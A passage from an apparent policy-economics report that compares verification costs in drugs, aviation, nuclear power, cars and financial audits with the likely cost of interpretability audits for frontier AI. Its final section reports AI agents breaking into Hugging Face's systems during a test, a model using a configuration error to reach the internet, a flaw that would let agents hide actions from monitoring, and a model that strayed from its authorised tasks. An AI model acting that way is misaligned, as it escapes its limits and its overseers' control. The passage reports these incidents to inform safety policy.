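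The 6.7% success rate may be too low for large companies. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, compared the number of drugs that 18 large companies took into trials from 2006 to 2022 with the number of first approvals, and found an average success rate of 14.3%. This is close to the 12.5% implied by the inputs of Sertkaya and colleagues, so a multiple of about five is more realistic for such companies.

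A falling success rate also does not necessarily mean waste. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies' use of biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show early whether a drug is having the intended effect. Based on the direct costs above, a drug that fails in phase 1 has cost about $19 million, compared with about $129 million for one that fails at the end of phase 3.

### What one trial costs

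Moore and colleagues estimated the cost of each of the 138 pivotal trials behind 59 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. They entered each trial's features, such as the number of patients, visits and countries, into software that contract research firms use to price their bids. The estimates leave out the cost of making the drug. The median was $19 million, and the estimates ranged from $2.1 million for a trial with four patients to $346.8 million for a heart-failure trial.

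Most of the variation came from the question that the trial had to answer.

| Feature of the trial | Mean estimated cost |
|---|---|
| No control group | $13.5 million |
| Any control group | $35.1 million |
| Placebo control | $28.8 million |
| Existing drug as control | $48.9 million |
| Surrogate outcome, such as a laboratory measurement | $24.0 million |
| Clinical outcome, such as death or hospital admission | $64.7 million |
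| Treatment for 26 weeks or less | $19.7 million |
| Treatment for more than 26 weeks | $51.7 million |
| 100 patients or fewer | $5.9 million |
| More than 1,000 patients | $77.2 million |

These features overlap, so their effects do not simply add up. A trial that counts deaths usually needs more patients and more time than one that measures blood pressure.

Small effects are expensive to detect. To compare average results in two groups of equal size, researchers need roughly

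*n* = 21*σ*²/*δ*²

patients in each group, where *δ* is the difference they want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The 21 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the drug shifts the average by half a standard deviation, the trial needs about 84 patients per group. If it shifts the average by a tenth, the trial needs 2,100. At the median of $41,117 per patient that Moore and colleagues report, the first trial would cost about $7 million and the second about $173 million.

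The most expensive trials aimed to show that a new drug was not meaningfully worse than an effective existing one. The margin that counts as "not meaningfully worse" is small, so *δ* is small too.

Based on these averages, pivotal trials cost about $73 million per approved drug. That is about 8% of Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of capitalised cost and 3% of the Tufts figure, although the samples and years differ. Moore and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the common belief that expensive trials are the main reason drugs cost so much to develop. Their argument holds only for the final, successful trials, because companies also pay for earlier phases, supporting studies and trials that fail.

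### Time as a cost

Time costs make up 45% of the Tufts estimate. Based on timings from Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug takes nearly ten years from the start of nonclinical work to approval, and just over seven from its first trial to approval. Schuhmacher and colleagues estimate that trials and review take eight to ten years. Delays also shorten the period in which patents and exclusivity let a company recover its costs.

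If approval came a year sooner after the end of phase 3, the capitalised cost would fall by about $85 million, or a tenth, without any change to the trials. Delays during a trial also cost cash. Swissinfo's *Why drugs are becoming more expensive to develop* cites a Tufts estimate that a phase 3 trial costs about $55,700 a day to run, or $1.7 million a month. Trials have also become more demanding, with the average phase 3 trial collecting about 929,000 data points in 2012 and nearly six million in 2025.

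Trials can finish sooner if they measure an outcome that appears earlier. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can win provisional approval by showing that a drug improves a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in later trials.

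A drug may improve a surrogate measure without helping patients. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011. Moore and colleagues note that companies have been slow and irregular in completing studies after approval, so patients may take a drug for years before anyone knows whether it helps.

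Exceptions to the 1962 standard have become normal. Of the 59 drugs that Moore and colleagues examined, 43 had an expedited review or an exemption from the two-trial rule, and 27 won approval on a single pivotal trial. The other 16 went through a standard review with two or more trials.

### Overlapping phases

Companies can also start one phase before the previous one ends, and they already do so to some extent. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, the stages would take 147 months to reach approval if they ran strictly one after another, but with the current overlap they take 117.

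Overlapping phases completely would usually be a bad investment. If a company in the worked example started phases 2 and 3 together, it would reach approval 27 months sooner and save about $245 million in capital costs per approved drug. But it would run phase 3 for all seven drugs that entered phase 2 instead of the two that passed it. Finishing the trials for the five extra drugs would add about $560 million, including capital costs. The company would then lose money unless the earlier sales were worth over $300 million.

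During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine companies started each trial phase on early results from the one before and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, a week after authorising the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The US government took on much of the financial risk of failure by placing large orders in advance and paying much of the development cost for several companies, including Moderna. Some vaccines did fail, including both of Merck's, which the company dropped in January 2021 after early trials gave weak results.

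The phase 3 trials enrolled about 30,000 participants for Moderna and 44,000 for Pfizer and BioNTech. They finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, and the main Pfizer result was based on 170 cases, which accumulated within months. Overlapping the phases would not have produced an answer as quickly for a rare disease.

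The shorter schedule left less time to observe side effects. The FDA required a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose before it would consider emergency use. Rare harms were likely to escape notice in any case. If *n* people take a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 20,000 vaccinated people, that is one in about 6,700. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in a few people per million. US agencies found it only after millions had been vaccinated, and paused the vaccine's use in April 2021. Longer follow-up would probably not have helped, because the clots appeared within weeks. Only a much larger trial could have caught them.

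Longer follow-up would mainly have helped show how long protection lasted and whether any harm appeared late. Early authorisation made both harder to study, because the companies then offered the vaccine to placebo recipients, which largely eliminated the comparison groups.

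## Whether a cost share shows what society will tolerate

Drug companies have had to prove that their products work since 1962, and aircraft companies have worked under some version of DO-178 since 1982. Using these fields as a benchmark for AI relies on an argument that people rarely spell out:

1. Some fields spend heavily on verification.
2. They have gone on spending for decades, so society accepts the cost.
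3. The conditions that made the cost acceptable there also hold for frontier AI.
4. Society would therefore accept a similar cost for frontier AI.

These fields all spend heavily on verification, but they verify different shares of the product. Certified software is only one part of an aircraft. If it made up a tenth of the cost of developing an airliner (an illustrative figure), spending 75% of the software budget on verification would add up to 7.5% of the total, a small part of the price an airline pays. A clinical trial tests the entire product. An interpretability audit is closer to a trial, because the model is most of what an AI developer sells, so the share that buyers accept for aircraft software is weak evidence of what they would accept for AI.

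### Who demanded the cost and who paid it

It is harder to show that society accepts a cost than that someone paid it. No law required anyone to prove the seL4 kernel correct, and the institute that led the work had public money. The project shows that a skilled team can prove a small kernel correct for roughly five times the cost of writing it. It is a poor test of whether buyers would pay that much, because seL4 is open source and its users get the proof free. The best sign of demand is that Boeing ran a helicopter's mission computer on seL4, but by then others had paid for the proof.

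Drug and aircraft companies pay for verification and can pass the cost on. For five years, US law bars rivals from relying on the trials of a drug with a new active ingredient to win approval for a copy, and patents often last longer. Meanwhile, the company can charge far more than the drug costs to make. Aircraft companies install the same certified software in every aircraft of a type, often for decades, which spreads the cost of verifying it.

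If verification costs *V* and a company sells *N* units of a product before a newer one replaces it, the company has to recover *V*/*N* from each unit. At $364 a line, the highest avionics rate given earlier, 100,000 lines of level A software would cost about $36 million to write and certify. Over a run of 1,000 aircraft, that is about $36,000 each, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. A drug that cost $879 million to develop and treats a million patients has to earn $879 from each of them to recover that cost.

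A frontier model also has many customers. The middle estimate above for an audit was $25 million, or $2.50 per subscriber with ten million subscribers. But the developer has no period of legal exclusivity, and if a newer model replaces the old one after a year, the developer has only that year to recover the cost.

Defenders of the benchmark can point out that Congress has kept the requirement that drugs work for more than sixty years, through many changes of government, though it has allowed exceptions and faster routes to approval. The FAA's own study of alternatives likewise favoured keeping DO-178C. For drugs and aircraft, this record is real evidence that society accepts the cost of verification when companies can recover it.

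### Products that never reach the market

Figures on verification costs come from products that reached the market. Suppose four firms each plan a product that costs 100 to build, and expect revenues of 120, 200, 260 and 400. Without a standard, all four products are worth building. A standard that adds 150 for verification raises the cost to 250, and only the last two remain worthwhile. An economist who surveys the market afterwards will find two profitable products, each with a verification share of 60%, but will have no data on the two that were abandoned.

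By the early 1980s companies were developing few drugs for rare diseases, because sales to a few thousand patients could not cover the cost of development. In 1983 Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which gives companies seven years of exclusivity and a tax credit for such drugs. A survey of drugs on sale in 1982 would have left out the drugs that companies had not developed because of the cost.

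The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, had a similar effect. Accounting Today reports that the law is widely credited with deterring many companies from going public. The companies that still list tend to be larger, with more complex audits, which partly explains why the average audit fee has risen from $2.38 million to $3.36 million. The average therefore depends partly on which companies chose not to list.

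A missing product is not always a loss. The 1962 drug law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, and some of the products that a standard prevents would have done more harm than good. Data on the products that reached the market can't show which of the prevented ones would have been useful.

### US nuclear power

Nuclear power in the United States is the usual example of an industry that safety rules priced out of the market, though people dispute how much the rules are to blame. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing reactors for a time and then issued hundreds of new requirements.

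*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, compares reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group's median overnight cost, which excludes interest, was 2.8 times as high, and its reactors took 2.2 times as long to build.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of it has other causes. Slow, troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so the later group would probably have cost more anyway. According to MPR News' *Building costs rise at US nuclear sites* (2012), utilities also designed plants while building them, had trouble managing huge workforces and faced soaring interest rates. The Breakthrough Institute itself concedes that rising wages and material prices, and a lack of standard designs, contributed.

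In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase for one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, cites the same 72% and adds that most observers blame regulation for the rising cost of labour. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious, because indirect costs also rise when managers run a site badly. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

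Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that rise to safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site, another 30% or so to redesign and research that had safety among several aims, and the remaining 40% or so to falling productivity that no rule directly caused. Safety therefore probably accounts for at least 30% of the rise. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the plant's total, and the split may differ elsewhere.

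Between the 1990s and 2020, US companies began only two nuclear projects. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020.

Nuclear power shows that society can tolerate a rule without tolerating the resulting price. Regulators and voters kept the safety requirements, but utilities stopped ordering reactors. The surcharge an industry can survive depends partly on whether its buyers have substitutes. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, while patients often have no substitute for a drug, which helps drug companies survive burdens far higher than nuclear power's surcharge of around 180%. That figure is therefore not a general limit on what society will tolerate.

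### Cars

In the US, car makers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and do not need government approval before selling a new model. The government tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls.

*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) estimates the cost of safety equipment linked to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, based on engineers taking sample vehicles apart and pricing the parts. The equipment cost $2,428 in the average 2019 passenger car, or 9.2% of the car's cost, which adds about 10% to the cost of a car without it. In light trucks and vans it cost $2,269, or 5.9%. These figures cover equipment such as seat belts and airbags and do not separate out the cost of checking that it works, so they aren't comparable to a verification share from avionics or drugs.

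Manufacturers would have installed some of that equipment without the rules. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 56% of the costs from 1968 to 2019 to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers added voluntarily. If the same split held for the 2019 car, the rules added about 5% to its cost.

Simons and colleagues put the total cost over those 52 years at just over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value of lost quality of life. In 2019 alone, the benefits were 23 times the costs. Drivers would presumably have paid more for protection worth that much, so an industry's spending can be well below what society would tolerate. More spending would not necessarily be worthwhile, because the ratio is an average. Seat belts may account for much of the benefit, and the next device may add little.

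### Audits of company accounts

Financial audits are the closest match in form to an AI audit, since an outside firm examines an organisation's internal records and reports on them. They are also cheap relative to revenue. FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, reports that audit fees are 0.116% of revenue at companies with revenues of $1–5 billion and 0.057% at larger ones. The International Federation of Accountants' *Audit Fees Survey* found an average of 0.12% at companies on major European exchanges between 2013 and 2018. The Manufacturers Alliance's *Audit Fee Benchmark* (2026) gives 0.09% for manufacturers in 2025.

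These percentages look tiny because they are shares of the whole company's revenue. A $25 million interpretability audit would be 25% of the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.125% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. That share of revenue would be ordinary for a financial audit. A developer that released four major models a year and audited each would spend 0.5% of its revenue on audits.

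The fees also leave out the work that companies do for their auditors. Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley requires an outside auditor to assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in its accounts. Thomson Reuters reports that Arcutis, which develops drugs for skin diseases, has spent $11 million complying with it, and that its auditor's fees rose 24% in one year. At the same congressional hearing, Cunningham, an academic at the University of Delaware, argued that a company can have strong controls and still misreport its finances. Sarbanes-Oxley has been law for over two decades, but people still dispute whether Section 404(b) is worth the money.

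Lawmakers made the burden easier to accept by exempting smaller companies, generally those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In a non-representative sample of 96 companies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. An exemption like this makes a rule look more tolerable than it would be if it applied to every company.

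| Case | Published cost | Cost base | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors finished after Three Mile Island (Breakthrough Institute) | 2.8 times the earlier median, from several causes | Construction cost without interest | Government regulator |
| Passenger cars, 2019 (Simons) | 9.2%, for equipment | Cost of the car | Manufacturer, with government tests and recalls |
| Company accounts (FEI Daily, IFAC, Manufacturers Alliance) | about 0.06–0.12%, for fees | Annual revenue | Outside auditor, paid by the company |

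### What made the costs acceptable

Strict rules have usually followed a highly visible accident. The 1962 drug law followed thalidomide, and Sarbanes-Oxley followed Enron. An accident can lead to new rules without killing anyone. New rules followed Three Mile Island, although the average radiation dose among the roughly two million people nearby was around a sixth of a chest X-ray. The Breakthrough Institute reports that long-term studies found no detectable effect on health.

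The amount people will pay for verification can therefore change within months. Testing a drug properly cost no less in 1962 than in 1960, but Congress had become willing to require it. An interpretability audit looks for deception, which is hard to see, and an audit that works prevents the accident that would have persuaded people to pay for it. If AI causes a disaster that the public can understand, people could become willing to pay much more for audits than present spending suggests.

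Who gets hurt also matters. Patients, drivers and airline passengers bear much of the harm when a product fails, and they or their insurers pay for the safety work in the price. Investors, who lose money when accounts are false, pay for audits through the companies they own. But if someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have been customers of its developer. Buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so a law would have to require the spending. The benchmark can still be useful, since nuclear rules protect a plant's neighbours as well as its customers.

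Finally, a cost is easier to bear if every competitor bears it. Suppose serving a customer costs an AI developer 100, the market price is 110, and an audit adds 8 to the cost. If all developers must pay for audits, the price can rise to 118 and the margin stays at 10. If only one developer pays and it has to match its rivals' price, its margin falls to 2. Any company that sells drugs or cars in the United States has to meet the same standards, wherever it is based. Nuclear plants, however, competed with coal plants, which did not have to meet nuclear safety rules. A national rule on AI audits would apply to everyone who sells models in that country, but not to rivals that sell only elsewhere.

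Whether the same conditions hold for AI is therefore uncertain and depends largely on what governments do. Experience in other fields supports the narrower conclusion that society would probably accept a heavy audit burden if a law imposed it on all competitors and the public had already seen what can go wrong.

### Deriving spending from risk

A rival approach ignores what other industries pay and starts from the harm that the spending prevents:

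justified spending = reduction in probability × people affected × value of a statistical life.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to save, on average, one life. The $14.2 million is the current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

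Suppose an audit reduces the probability of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. It saves 100,000/10,000 = 10 expected lives, which justifies spending up to 10 × $14.2 million = $142 million. This is more than the $80 million of the high audit estimate above. It is also 142% of the cost of a $100 million training run, which would look extravagant next to a financial audit. This approach doesn't depend on the size of the training budget, so it avoids disputes over which cost base to use.

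The reduction in probability is hard to estimate. An audit only prevents harm if the model is dangerous, the auditors find out, and the developer acts. If the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster, the audit has a 20% chance of detecting the problem, and the developer then has a 50% chance of fixing it, the audit reduces the probability of disaster by 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured any of these three numbers for a frontier model. Solving the formula for the reduction at which the audit breaks even avoids having to choose them. With 100,000 lives at stake, the $80 million audit breaks even if it reduces the probability by 1 in 17,750, and the $25 million audit if it reduces it by 1 in 56,800. Readers can then judge whether an audit is likely to achieve that much.

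The approach has other weaknesses. The value of a statistical life reflects small risks to individuals, and people may care much more about losing a whole city than about the same number of separate deaths. The formula as stated counts only deaths, not injuries or damage. It shows what would be worth paying, but governments and companies often ignore that.

It also gives a ceiling on spending rather than a budget, because the first dollars usually reduce risk the most. Suppose spending *x* reduces the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *p*e^(−*kx*), so that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Spending plus expected loss, *x* + *pL*e^(−*kx*), is lowest at *x* = ln(*kpL*)/*k*. As a fraction of the original expected loss *pL*, this is ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = *kpL*, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb (2002) proved the same bound for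 information security under broader assumptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents and concludes that a company that spends more is over-insuring.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British law on workplace safety allows much more spending than that. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, the Court of Appeal defined the phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. An owner may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. Under the judgment, cost counts for less as the risk grows.

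In practice, inspectors divide the cost of a measure by its benefit and compare the result with a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for the factor and judges each case separately. Its rules of thumb are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. They go back to evidence HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

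HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would save an expected 0.005 lives and prevent some injuries, a benefit worth £9,283 at 2003 values. Applying a factor of 10 raises this to about £93,000, which the company might reasonably have to spend. The 37% bound would limit spending to about £3,400.

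The two answers differ by a factor of 27 because they serve different purposes. Gordon and Loeb asked how much a firm should spend to protect itself against its own losses. The British test protects workers and neighbours from risks that someone else profits from, and it deliberately makes the owner pay more than the estimated value of the harm. Frontier AI is closer to the second situation. In the worked case, a factor of 2 would raise the ceiling from $142 million to $284 million, and a factor of 10 would raise it to $1.42 billion. The factor also leaves room for error in the estimated risk reduction. If the audit reduced the probability by only 1 in 100,000, a factor of 10 would still justify spending $142 million.

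HSE does not let companies use these calculations to avoid a legal duty or justify an intolerable risk, and it requires strong evidence for departing from established good practice. If a safety measure only postpones production, companies may count little more than the interest on the delayed income as a cost. By that rule, an AI developer whose audit delayed a release could count the full value of missed sales only if it had lost them for good.

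The disproportion factor is better evidence of what society will tolerate than a cost share, because a court and a regulator chose it to state how far safety should outweigh money. However, it comes from one country's law, and most of its applications involve risks that engineers can estimate from experience.

### Jones's estimate for existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses the value of life to consider how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, to which Americans responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. This argument again infers what society will tolerate from what it has given up, and Jones grants that there is little sense that the 4% was the right amount.

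The main calculation weighs consumption today against the chance of surviving to enjoy the future. With total spending of *X* years' GDP, the risk of extinction is

*δ* = *δ*₀[(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*X*],

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the part of it that money can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that part that one year's GDP would remove. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, with one year's GDP removing half of the removable part. The danger comes ten years from now, a life is worth $10 million (180 times average annual consumption), and future generations count for nothing.

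Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These results appear too high, at least in the March 2025 version, because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but seems to count only one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. It reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

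With both counted over ten years, the baseline justifies no spending, since even the first and most effective dollar buys only about 42 cents of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and Jones's 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending is therefore still justified for people who accept those estimates, but not at the conservative 1% that Jones chose.

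Growiec and Prettner use a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and also reach a high figure. They find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even if the risk is at the low end of expert estimates. They assume that the payment removes the danger completely and that advanced AI would otherwise bring economic growth of 30% a year. The payment is therefore the most that a guarantee of safety, which no audit offers, would be worth.

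All these sums are far larger than the price of an audit. One per cent of US GDP, about $290 billion a year, would pay for more than 3,000 audits at the high estimate of $80 million each. Whether an audit is worth buying therefore depends almost entirely on how much it reduces the risk. Jones also notes that AI developers impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs to fund safety research.

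## What AI developers and governments have accepted so far

Risk calculations estimate how much society ought to spend on AI safety. AI developers and governments have agreed to much less, often in vague terms. Developers have promised computing power for safety research and paused some training, and governments have begun to write audits into law. Almost none of these measures cover interpretability audits, so they are only indirect evidence of what audit costs people would tolerate.

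### Promised and proposed shares

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The words "secured to date" limit the base to computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its total has grown since. Suppose the company had 100 units then and the total doubled every year. Setting aside 20 units for four years would take 20% of the total on the first day, 1.25% on the last, and about 3.7% over the whole period. If OpenAI instead meant 20 units spread over the four years, or 5 a year, the average would be 0.9%.

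The team seems to have received very little of the computing power OpenAI promised it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team agreed it never came close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips, and the company disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker report, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

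Even so, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promised 20% meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. If OpenAI planned to provide most of it at the end, a team with 1–2% would have been on schedule.

The promise also became broader. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for controlling superintelligent systems, which it described as additional to making current models such as ChatGPT safe. In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, including what percentage safety research was getting if not 20%. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the company replied that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing to safety-related research over multiple years. If all safety-related research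 counts, OpenAI could meet part of the 20% with work it was already doing.

Anthropic has said that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The paper also cites Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers took at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If everything else counts as research, safety took roughly 4% of all compute. The safety figure covers one week at one company. Safety research also includes much besides checking finished models, so the share for verification must be smaller.

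Outside researchers have asked for much more. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A one-third share is a burden of 50%, or 50 cents for every dollar of other research. But the money would cover many unsolved problems, including interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse, so audits would receive only part of it. Bengio and colleagues also wanted regulators to make developers give outside auditors "white-box" access from the start of development, so that auditors could inspect a model's internals.

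*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, would have the government set minimum shares of compute that developers must use for outside customers and for safety research. Developers could use the rest to make models more capable. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause.

Gan's model estimates what customers would lose under such a rule. It starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If customers will accept losing up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, the developer can raise the safety share to about 15% and cut the customers' share to about 35%. Customers lose a smaller percentage of services than of compute because Gan assumes that services grow with the square root of compute, and √(35.2/45)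 is about 0.885. Gan chose the 11.5% limit, so the model doesn't show whether customers would accept that loss.

### The 17% estimate for the EU's AI Act

The best-known estimate of what AI regulation costs comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study covered the proposed AI Act, now the EU's main law on AI. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* gives the figure as 17% of total AI investment costs.

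The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used the 17% to estimate a cost for the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller wrote that the Act would also cut AI investment by almost 20%. The €31 billion appears to be 17% of all expected AI spending, which implies spending of about €180 billion over the five years.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the same researchers as the study, calls this a misuse of their figure. The main costs fall only on high-risk systems, such as software that grades students, and the study assumed these make up 10% of AI systems. On that assumption, the 17% becomes 1.7% of all AI spending, and the €31 billion becomes about €3 billion. Even this is too high, because the 17% applies only to a company that doesn't yet meet any of the requirements. Most companies already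 test their systems for accuracy, for example.

In the terms used here, 17% is closer to a burden than to a surcharge, because it compares the cost of compliance with the cost of a product that has had none of this work. It includes paperwork, data checks and human oversight as well as verification. The Commission's own proposal gave lower figures. For a high-risk system costing about €170,000, it estimated €6,000–7,000 for compliance and another €3,000–7,500 for verification. Verification alone would be about 2–4% of the system's cost.

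Companies without a quality management system, the internal procedures that control how they build and check products, would have to pay for one too. CEPS estimated that it would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a small firm selling a single €170,000 system, the set-up alone would cost more than the product. A firm with ten such systems could spread the set-up cost across them, at €19,300–33,000 each. CEPS considers the Center for Data Innovation's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business too high, partly because many firms already have such procedures.

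Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticise the Commission's analysis and comment on the Center's. A €31 billion figure still appeared in March 2026 in the title of an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, though it may come from a different calculation. The article argued for removing extra costs from makers of machines and medical devices (Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*).

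None of these estimates applies to frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during negotiations, and a €170,000 system costs hundreds of times less than a $100 million training run. The Act is still evidence that lawmakers accepted the estimated costs in principle, though they have not yet made companies pay them. The EU adopted it in 2024 with these estimates available, then postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 before companies had to meet them. Most now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

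### Pauses and delays

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the attack. The pause applied to models that OpenAI planned to release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

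OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted on 1 October after barring internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days. The Reuters story in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other reports say 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause.

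OpenAI has not said what the pauses cost. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing for research and a pause leaves all of it idle, eleven days would cost about $300 million, nearly four times the high estimate of $80 million for an interpretability audit. The true cost is probably lower because a developer can move some chips to other work. Still, a company that can absorb such a pause is unlikely to forgo an audit because of its price alone.

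OpenAI paused because its agents had gained access they should not have had, and it used the time to strengthen its defences. Strict rules in other industries have also usually followed visible accidents, so the pauses are weak evidence that a developer would pay for an audit before an accident.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their review covered the controls around the models, which can be worth checking even if nobody understands the models' internals.

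Developers also held back products and research. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. The shelved release is better evidence that developers will tolerate costs, because OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product over how it behaved. But OpenAI made that decision itself and could reverse it.

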